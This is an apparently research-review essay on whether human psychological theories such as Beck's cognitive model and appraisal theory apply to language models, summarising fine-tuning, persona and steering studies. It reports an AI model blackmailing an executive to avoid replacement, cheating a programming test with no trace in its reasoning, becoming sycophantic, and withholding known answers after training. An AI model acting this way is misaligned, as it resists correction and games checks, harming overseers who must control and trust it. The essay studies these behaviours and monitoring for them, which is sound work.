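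A model might also have learned just a topic and a tone, so that training on "incapable" thoughts made it talk negatively about competence. If so, training should raise "incapable" replies above the other negative replies by as much as it raises "capable" replies above the other positive ones. On the researchers' scale, the first increase was 0.36 and the second was 0.17, so the models had learned something more specific than a topic and a tone. This analysis was exploratory, but the pattern appeared in all ten models.

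Presenting the same sentences differently weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The average shift in Llama 3.1 8B was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, 13.8 when they were entries in the model's own thought record (a form used in therapy), and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. So a developer can't make such sentences harmless just by labelling them as examples. With insecure code, by contrast, an innocent reason for the request largely removed the broader effect.

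The experiment with Sam also raises doubts about whether the models acquired a belief about themselves. Whichever way the researchers presented the sentences, the models' judgments about themselves changed about as much as their judgments about Sam and about Jordan, who never appeared in training. A person who feels incapable doesn't usually think everyone else is incapable too. The models seem to have learned something closer to an outlook on people in general.

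In three of the networks, Wu and colleagues also measured how training changed the model's activations on the 12 questions about immediate thoughts. They then added that change to the untrained model's activations as it answered the other questions. The largest resulting shifts in its answers were 30% to 60% as big as those from training. The answers at different levels therefore partly share a cause inside the network. Beck's model would suggest this, but many other accounts of a consistent character would predict it too.

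### "I don't know"

The questionnaire follows Beck's theory closely, so it isn't a neutral test of it. A better test is whether the training changes behaviour on ordinary tasks. One task used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, with "I don't know" added as an option. If Beck's theory applies, a model trained on "incapable" thoughts should choose that option more often, just as the man who thinks he is incompetent doesn't apply for jobs.

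The table covers only questions that both versions answered correctly when "I don't know" wasn't an option. It gives the average probability of choosing "I don't know" once that option was added.

| Model | Trained on "incapable" | Trained on "capable" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (three training runs) | 9.8% to 12.9% | 3.1% to 4.4% | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 4.0 |

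Wu and colleagues put this at about three to six times as often. The gap is consistent, and the training data contained no factual questions of this kind. Copying the phrase "I don't know" doesn't explain the result. The phrase appeared in only four of the 343 "incapable" replies and in five of the "worthless" replies, yet training on the "worthless" replies had a smaller effect.

The extra caution doesn't seem to reflect better judgment, which would have produced more abstentions on the questions the model was likely to get wrong. In the first Llama run, the gap between the versions was 6.8 points over all questions and 6.7 points on those both could answer correctly. The comparison is also between opposite beliefs, so some of the gap may come from "capable" training making a model less willing to admit ignorance.

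A second forecast was correct in all five training runs. Models trained on "worthless" thoughts were less likely than those trained on "worthy" ones to state a need of their own, such as rest or fair treatment. The difference was 12.5 to 15.3 points in four runs and 6.9 points in the Gemma run. It was smaller for the other two pairs of beliefs.

The theory's record on the other tasks was mixed. The researchers predicted in advance which pair of beliefs would matter most for each task, but for most of the 17 measures that pair didn't clearly stand out. Confidence and trust varied with whether a belief was positive or negative, regardless of which belief it was. Models trained on positive beliefs accepted bad deals in a negotiation more often, the opposite of the forecast. With only three pairs to choose from, some forecasts would come true by chance. The two successes are encouraging, but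 they don't show that Beck's model reliably predicts behaviour in general.

### Neater in the models than in people

Wu and colleagues also gave 515 adults a shorter, Chinese version of the questionnaire. People who chose more negative replies tended to report lower self-esteem, more loneliness and more symptoms of depression, as expected if the questionnaire is valid. The 55 people above the usual cut-off for depression chose a negative reply 36.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for everyone else.

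However, the specific negative beliefs were barely distinct. If "incapable" were a separate belief, people who chose it in questions about coping should choose it more often than "worthless" or "unlovable" in questions about memory. On average, the correlation between levels was only 0.01 higher for the same negative belief than for a different one, compared with 0.13 higher for positive beliefs.

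The models therefore fit the theory more neatly than the people did. One likely reason is that each model was trained on text written to express a single belief, while a person can feel incapable and unlovable at once. Patients in therapy might also have more distinct beliefs than this mostly healthy sample. The experiment shows that a model can take on the pattern Beck described, but it's poor evidence that people have it.

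Even in the models, one result was unexpected. Training on "unlovable" thoughts raised choices of "worthless" by 13.7 points and "unlovable" by only 9.5. The clinicians also confused these two more than any other pair of negative beliefs, so the replies expressing them may have been too similar. Or the three-way division may be wrong. Beck and colleagues write that most core beliefs come down to being incompetent or unlovable, and that patients see themselves as worthless because of these supposed defects. On that view, feeling unlovable should lead to feeling worthless. But nobody predicted this result, and it's easy to find an explanation afterwards.

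The study also can't show that Beck's theory is better than its rivals. Both the training replies and the questionnaire divide beliefs into worth, connection and competence, and any theory with the same division would have led to the same forecasts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this.

Another result also fits Beck's model badly. Subtracting each reply's likelihood after the bare instruction "Say something" from its score reduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B to 6.1 points, and the shift no longer favoured the trained belief over others of the same tone. Most of the effect was therefore a preference for certain kinds of sentence, whatever the question. A model that prefers incapable-sounding sentences everywhere will choose them at every level, even if no core belief shapes coping or memory.

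In Beck's account, a belief can lie dormant until a relevant event triggers it, although in the most severe depressions it may stay active almost regardless of what is happening. A general preference for sentences that sound incapable might also explain part of the "I don't know" result. That would matter for the theory, but the user goes without the answer in either case.

### Separating the effect from emergent misalignment

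Emergent misalignment also involves narrow training with broad effects, so Wu and colleagues checked whether they had produced another case of it. They asked their trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B the eight questions from Betley and colleagues and collected 800 answers from each version. No version gave more than one misaligned answer. Versions of the same model trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports gave misaligned answers 8.9% to 17.4% of the time. The belief-trained models also refused harmful requests at least 94% of the time.

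This is good evidence that the two kinds of training produce different results. A model that describes itself negatively doesn't start recommending crimes. But a low score on eight questions can't rule out every kind of harm, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that models with the same misalignment rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways.

The mechanism may still be similar. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in a network's activations that seem to represent a character and exist before fine-tuning. Blocking them during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers. Wu and colleagues reproduced part of a belief's effect by adding one direction. Training on insecure code might strengthen a malicious character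 that the model already represents, and training on "incapable" thoughts might strengthen a timid one.

### Using a theory to decide what to test

A theory can be useful as a forecast even if it adds nothing as a template. A template has to produce better replies than other ways of organising them, which EmoLLM's appraisal headings didn't do when the researchers used them only as a prompt. A forecast just has to lead developers to a problem they would otherwise miss. For example, the "incapable" models answered about as many questions correctly as the "capable" ones when they had to choose an answer, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the difference between them. Beck's model gave the researchers a reason to add "I don't know" to the options.

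A bad theory also does less harm as a forecast than as the basis for a reward. A reward built on it may make every reply worse, whereas a developer who runs a test it suggested and finds nothing has lost a little time.

If a developer trains a companion chatbot on lines such as "I'm hopeless at this stuff" to make it more relatable, Beck's model suggests checking whether it now withholds answers it knows or gives up when a user disagrees. Wu and colleagues recommend auditing first-person training data for the beliefs it expresses as well as its content, and testing the model in roles the data didn't cover. In their experiments, 44% to 88% of the shift remained when the model was given an ordinary assistant's instructions or none. Describing the belief in a prompt often had similar effects on behaviour without any training.

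Developers should also check how confidence affects a model. Anthropic trained Claude on stories about a calm AI that copes well with self-criticism, and developers could test whether such stories make a model guess when it should admit ignorance. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) notes that instilling even beneficial values can have unexpected side effects, as when training for warmth makes a model less accurate.

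Researchers have also used psychological theories other than Beck's in this way. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on questionnaires about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Training on as few as 36 items changed the models' behaviour on unrelated tasks to resemble that of people who score highly on those traits.

A forecast needs a matched control as much as a template does. Many people with no training in psychology would guess that a model trained to sound incapable will say "I don't know" more often. To find out what Beck's model adds, researchers could show the training data to people who don't know the theory, or to a language model, and ask them to predict the results on the same tasks. Wu and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

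Forecasts based on measurements of the model are another rival. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicts unintended behaviour by running a model on summaries of the training data, without training it. In one case it predicted a rate of 23.2% when the true rate after training was 63.4%, a large error, but checks of the data's keywords and meaning had predicted no change. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) also found that many failures can be predicted before training, though only for fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly.

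These methods can work without a theory about the data, but a theory can suggest behaviours that nobody has thought to measure. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* released 6,575 datasets with known effects on eight behaviours, and researchers could use them to compare the two approaches.

Such a comparison should also count side effects that a theory fails to predict. Wu and colleagues tested their models on 40 messages from people in distress. After training on the neutral replies, Llama 3.1 8B suggested seeking help 33 percentage points less often than before, and Qwen3-8B 23 points less often. The researchers attribute the drop to training a model to talk like an ordinary person, which has nothing to do with what the model believes about itself. An audit based only on Beck's model would therefore have missed this change, which could be the most dangerous one in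 the study for a mental-health chatbot.

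## Whether networks work the way the human theories describe

The drop in suggestions to seek help makes sense if a chatbot is something like a character whose way of talking is linked to its other traits. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this view for Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model*, and it is the best argument for expecting human psychology to apply to language models.

The argument starts with pretraining, where a model has to keep track of what the people in a novel or a forum thread want and believe in order to predict the next words. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model continues the story with David writing her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues call the characters a model can write this way personas. They argue that post-training selects and refines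 one of them, the Assistant, and that users mostly talk to this character.

The account offers an explanation of emergent misalignment. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's code is probably careless or hostile, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like that sort of person. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for bullying. Training on flaws the user asked for is more like praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

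Evidence also comes from models' activations, where researchers found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

If this account is right, a theory of which traits go together in people should help predict which traits go together in a chatbot, because the chatbot's character comes from writing about people. But the account is about the character, and process correspondence is about the network that writes it. In the same way, a novelist can write a convincing panic attack while calm. Knowing how panic works would help a reader guess what the character does next, but it wouldn't help them work out how the novelist's brain produced the scene.

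Some model behaviour doesn't resemble that of any human character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that this was correct and then answered "No". Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the network's limited skill at playing the Assistant. That may be correct, but it leaves few observations that could count against their account, since human-like behaviour supports it and odd behaviour can be attributed to the network playing the character badly. They also warn that researchers may recognise concepts left over from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would make the internal evidence look too favourable to the account.

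The Assistant's preferences can also show up in text the model writes as the user. In one test, a user's message said that a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and helping to poison a city's water, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the message. It gave a probability of 88% to the result that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other. Across many versions of this test, the base model typically gave each result about 50%. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

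### Emotion concepts that change behaviour

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for human-like concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the network's activations over its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. After removing some unrelated variation, they had a direction for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

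The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers raised the stated dose from 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in the network's later layers, although the user still sounded cheerful. The network evidently combined the dose with the rest of the message.

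To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers used steering, which means adding the vectors to the network's activations or subtracting them as it runs. One test gave the model a chance to blackmail an executive who was about to have it replaced. This test used an earlier version of the model because the final version too often identified the scenario as a test. Another test set a programming task with a speed requirement that no legitimate solution could meet, but that the model could pass by exploiting a pattern in the test data.

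| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |

These effects are large, and a generally negative mood doesn't explain them, since steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. In the programming task, steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat without leaving any clear sign of desperation in what it wrote, so a developer who read only the model's reasoning would have missed the cause.

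Steering towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the model normally explained why this was probably coincidence. When steered towards "loving", it called the paintings "a profound gift". This fits the earlier finding that training a model to sound warm makes it more likely to agree with false beliefs.

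The experiments show that the network contains information about emotions and uses it, but they also show differences from human emotion. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the network's emotion vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words. The researchers looked for a more lasting emotional state and didn't find convincing evidence of one, though their methods could have missed it.

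The network also uses the same emotion vectors for the Assistant, the user and fictional characters. One set represents the emotions of whoever is speaking and another represents those of the other person, so the set that applies to each person changes when the speaker does. The self-other overlap method assumes that a network represents itself separately from other people, but at least for emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues found no representation reserved for the Assistant.

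None of this tests appraisal theory. The Tylenol example shows that the network takes account of what an event means, but the researchers didn't separately measure whether it inferred who was to blame or whether the user could cope.

### The case for non-human alternatives

In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) argue that researchers rely too much on comparisons with people. They used a program to check whether the wording of abstracts treated a technology more like a "he" or "she" than an "it". Among papers on large language models, the share with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024.

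Their main concern is the assumptions behind the wording. They identify five and suggest alternatives to each.

| Human-like assumption | Non-human alternative | Evidence they give |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like methods are the best way to train models | Process text as raw bytes instead of pieces of words; reason in activations instead of sentences | Byte-based models show promise against problems such as sensitivity to spelling errors; examples made of random tokens can help as much as a written chain of thought |
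| Models must reason about human values to be safe and helpful | Write precise rules for each role; keep outputs within set limits, as engineers do with control systems | Models can learn to follow instructions without training on instructions |
| Tests for people also suit models | Design tests around how models are trained | Models do worse on tasks and answers that are rare in their training text |
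| Human-like behaviour reflects human-like intentions | Treat it as role-play | Apparent deception depends on the prompt and context |
| Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Give users structured forms and guided steps | Structured, sometimes unintuitive prompts often work better than ordinary conversation |

The evidence is uneven. The training results show that human-like methods aren't always necessary, which agrees with the maze experiment, where shuffled records worked as well as correct ones. The suggestions for alignment are mostly untested. Nobody has shown that a chatbot built on control theory would comfort people better than one built on a theory of empathy. Ibrahim and Cheng themselves say that thinking about models in human terms has led to major advances, including chain-of-thought prompting, and they want researchers to use it alongside other approaches.

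The role-play view that Ibrahim and Cheng recommend is one of the sources of Marks and colleagues' persona account. On both views, a researcher can sensibly describe the character in human terms but shouldn't assume that the network producing it works like a person. The two groups disagree mainly about how useful those descriptions are. Marks and colleagues think the descriptions help developers predict what training will do, while Ibrahim and Cheng worry that they lead developers to overlook other solutions.

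### What a psychological claim about a model requires

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) offers a way to decide how much evidence such descriptions need. It combines two traditions in psychology, one for establishing what a score means and the other for establishing whether a study supports its conclusions about cause and effect. Lin calls the combination dual validity. Research on language models needs both because researchers often treat the same output as a measurement of the model and as the result of an experiment on it.

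The evidence required depends on the claim. The table applies Lin's four levels to claims like those in the earlier cases.

| Level | Example of a claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model as a tool | GPT-4 can score other models' replies for empathy | Accuracy against a known standard, and stable results when the wording changes |
| Describing a model's behaviour | Models reason at Kohlberg's fifth stage | Evidence that the score measures what its name suggests, and controls for the test conditions |
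| Simulating people | A model can predict how people will rate films | All of the above, and a match with human data that survives changes to the test |
| Modelling the mind | A model represents itself and others as an empathetic brain does | All of the above, and evidence that its internal processes tell us something about human ones |

Many claims fail at the start because the scores are unreliable. In one study that Lin describes, researchers reversed many of a model's moral preferences just by relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". In another, models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. Unreliability limits what a score can predict:

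highest possible correlation with an outcome = √reliability

If a personality test has a reliability of 0.40, its scores can't correlate with anything at more than about 0.63, even if personality fully determines the outcome.

A model's score on a psychological questionnaire can be reliable without measuring the trait it is named for. In people, a high score on an anxiety questionnaire is supposed to come from a process that evaluates threats. A model might agree that it worries about the future because those words often appear together in its training text. Lin calls this mechanistic substitution. Human theories can also predict the opposite of what models do. In simulations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority figure tells people to give someone electric shocks, models instructed to be highly agreeable refused much earlier than those with no assigned personality.

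Lin goes too far in treating next-token prediction as the opposite of a psychological process. Training rewards prediction, but that doesn't determine what kind of computation a network learns in order to predict well. A network could predict an angry character's next line by first working out whom the character blames. The steering experiments provide some of the evidence Lin asks for, because they show that an internal representation of desperation affects what the model does. They don't show that the model is desperate in the way a person would be.

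Lin proposes defining computational analogues, which keep a concept's role in a theory without assuming that it works the same way in models as in people. An analogue of anxiety might be a tendency to express uncertainty, use negative language and hesitate. Tests designed for models have had some success. When researchers inferred values from models' free writing instead of questionnaires, the results largely reproduced the structure of values that Shalom Schwartz had found in people.

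### Swapping one person's appraisal for another's

Researchers can test for part of appraisal theory without looking inside a network. They can keep an event the same, change its appraisal, and check whether the emotion the model predicts changes too.

For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 accounts of real emotional events. Each writer explained how relevant and how certain the event had seemed, how well it had fit their goals, how much control they had felt over it and who they thought was responsible. They then rated 22 more specific appraisals and reported their emotions. For 500 of the accounts, five other people read the story and answered the same questions on the writer's behalf.

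Suppose a man misses his sister's wedding because of a cancelled flight. He blames himself for booking the last flight of the day, but a reader blames the airline. The researchers would give a model the story once with his explanation and once with the reader's. If the model uses the appraisal, its predicted emotion should move from guilt towards anger. They measured how closely the changes in the model's predictions matched the differences between the two people's answers.

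Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 9B mostly responded in the expected direction. Predictions of an emotion's strength depended most on whether the event suited the person's goals, as the theory says they should. Llama 3.1 8B and PsyLLM, a model fine-tuned on counselling conversations, responded more weakly. EmoLlama, a model fine-tuned to analyse emotion, hardly responded. All the models responded less consistently for positive emotions.

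This shows the stronger models use information about appraisals when someone supplies it. Sun and colleagues point out that it doesn't prove the models reason causally. People's explanations may also contain emotional words, so a model might rely on those instead of the appraisal. Testing the models with those words removed would be a useful control.

The result also doesn't show that models work out appraisals for themselves on the way to an emotion, and another of the experiments suggests that they may not. Given only the story, Claude and GPT-5.2 identified negative emotions better than human readers did, scoring 0.64 and 0.63 against 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers added appraisals that the models had written themselves, all six models' scores fell, GPT-5.2's by 0.10 and Claude's by 0.06.

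If the models normally inferred the emotion from appraisals, writing the appraisals out should have helped, or at least done no harm. But their explanations tended to use exaggerated emotional language, which may have caused the harm instead. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about having an untrained model write down a user's appraisals before it replies.

Sun and colleagues also found that models handle relevance well but struggle with control and responsibility, which children learn to understand later. Working out who was responsible may just be harder for any system, so, as with Kohlberg's stages, this isn't evidence that models develop as children do.

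### Anger without a grievance

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, traced the parts of a network that produce emotional writing. They gave Llama 3.2 3B short descriptions of everyday events and told it to reply to each with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. By comparing activations across the six replies to each event, they found a direction in the activations for each emotion. They then identified the neurons and attention heads (units that pass information between tokens) that pushed the activations most strongly in that direction.

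Switching off two to four of these neurons in each layer sharply reduced the internal signal for the emotion, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. This test is partly circular, because the researchers had chosen the neurons for their contribution to that signal. The reverse experiment is more convincing. When the researchers removed the instruction about emotion and stimulated the selected parts instead, 99.65% of the replies expressed the intended emotion, according to a model judge.

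This is strong evidence that the network uses these parts to express emotion, but the experiment bypasses appraisal. One prompt described a brainstorming session that led to a successful product launch, and told the model to reply in anger. In Lazarus's theory, anger requires someone to blame, and nobody in this event was to blame. The circuit produces an angry style whether or not the event gives any reason for anger.

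The same kind of control may not work in every model. When the researchers steered Qwen2.5 7B with simpler emotion directions, they succeeded more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise, but less than 5% of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. They suspect that safety training makes the model harder to steer toward negative emotions.

Ala Tak and others came closer to testing appraisal theory in *Mechanistic interpretability of emotion inference in large language models* (2025). They changed a network's internal representations of appraisals and found that its output shifted roughly as the theory predicts, which suggests that networks can use appraisals internally. However, as Wang and colleagues note, the study was about recognising emotions in text, not expressing them, and some of its interventions had unstable effects across layers.

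Showing that a network follows the human order of steps would take more evidence than this. For the man who missed the wedding, researchers would need to find separate representations of blame and anger. Changing the blame should change the anger, but changing the anger directly should not change the blame. If researchers block the representation of blame, the story should not produce anger by any other route. Even a clear result would fit some versions of the theory better than others, since Lazarus and Scherer disagreed about how the process works in humans.

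### Measuring a trade-off with a model of politeness

A theory of human thought can also serve as a measuring instrument. In one model of polite speech, a speaker weighs up being informative, being kind and making a good impression:

value of a remark = a × informativeness + b × kindness + c × impression

Suppose a friend asks what you thought of their bad poem. The scores below are invented, and they leave out the impression you make.

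| Remark | Informativeness | Kindness | Value if a = 0.7, b = 0.3 | Value if a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | Value if a = 0.3, b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| "It was amazing" | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Someone who cares most about informing the friend will say it was terrible, someone who cares most about kindness will say it was amazing, and someone who cares equally about both will choose the vague remark in the middle. Researchers can use many such choices to estimate how much weight a speaker gives each goal.

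In *Using cognitive models to reveal value trade-offs in language models* (2025), Sonia Murthy and colleagues found that reasoning models gave more weight to being informative than to being kind. When they followed open models through post-training, the weights on these values shifted most near the start. The choice of base model had a more lasting effect than the choice of feedback data or training method.

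The formula's weights can be useful even if the network doesn't calculate these three quantities. Economists can describe how shoppers trade price against quality without assuming that shoppers calculate the trade-off. But the formula has to predict choices that the researchers didn't use to estimate the weights, and the weights have to stay much the same when the questions are reworded. If both conditions hold, a developer could use the weights to check whether training for warmth has made a chatbot less willing to give bad news.

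### Which kinds of borrowing depend on the network

Most of the borrowing in the nine cases doesn't require networks to work the way the human theories describe. Appraisal headings, a reward based on the Empathy Cycle, teachers' decisions and psychologists' principles could all improve a model's replies however the network produces them, and developers can test those replies on users. Nor does a match between network and theory guarantee that borrowing will help. A network that already reasoned like a doctor might gain nothing from instructions to do so, which is one possible explanation for GPT-4's results with diagnostic prompts.

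A human theory can predict how training will change a model even if the model doesn't work the way the theory describes. For Beck's theory to predict that training on "incapable" remarks would make a model say "I don't know" more often, seeing oneself as incapable and saying "I don't know" only had to go together in the characters the model had learned to write.

Self-other overlap depends much more on networks working the way the human theory describes. Deception on the burglar test fell, whatever the activations represent, but the reason to expect honesty in unfamiliar situations is that the training reproduces something that makes people care about each other.

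Whether a model works the way a theory describes also matters when a developer treats the model's written steps as a record of how it decided. For example, a supportive chatbot may write that a user feels helpless and then suggest one small task. That note is useful to the user if the suggestion is good, but it helps someone investigate harmful advice only if it affected that advice.

Monitoring a model depends less on whether it works the way human theories describe. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using emotion vectors as alarms while a model is working. This requires activation of the "desperate" vector to rise reliably before the model cheats or threatens someone. Developers can measure whether it does without knowing whether desperation works the same way in people.
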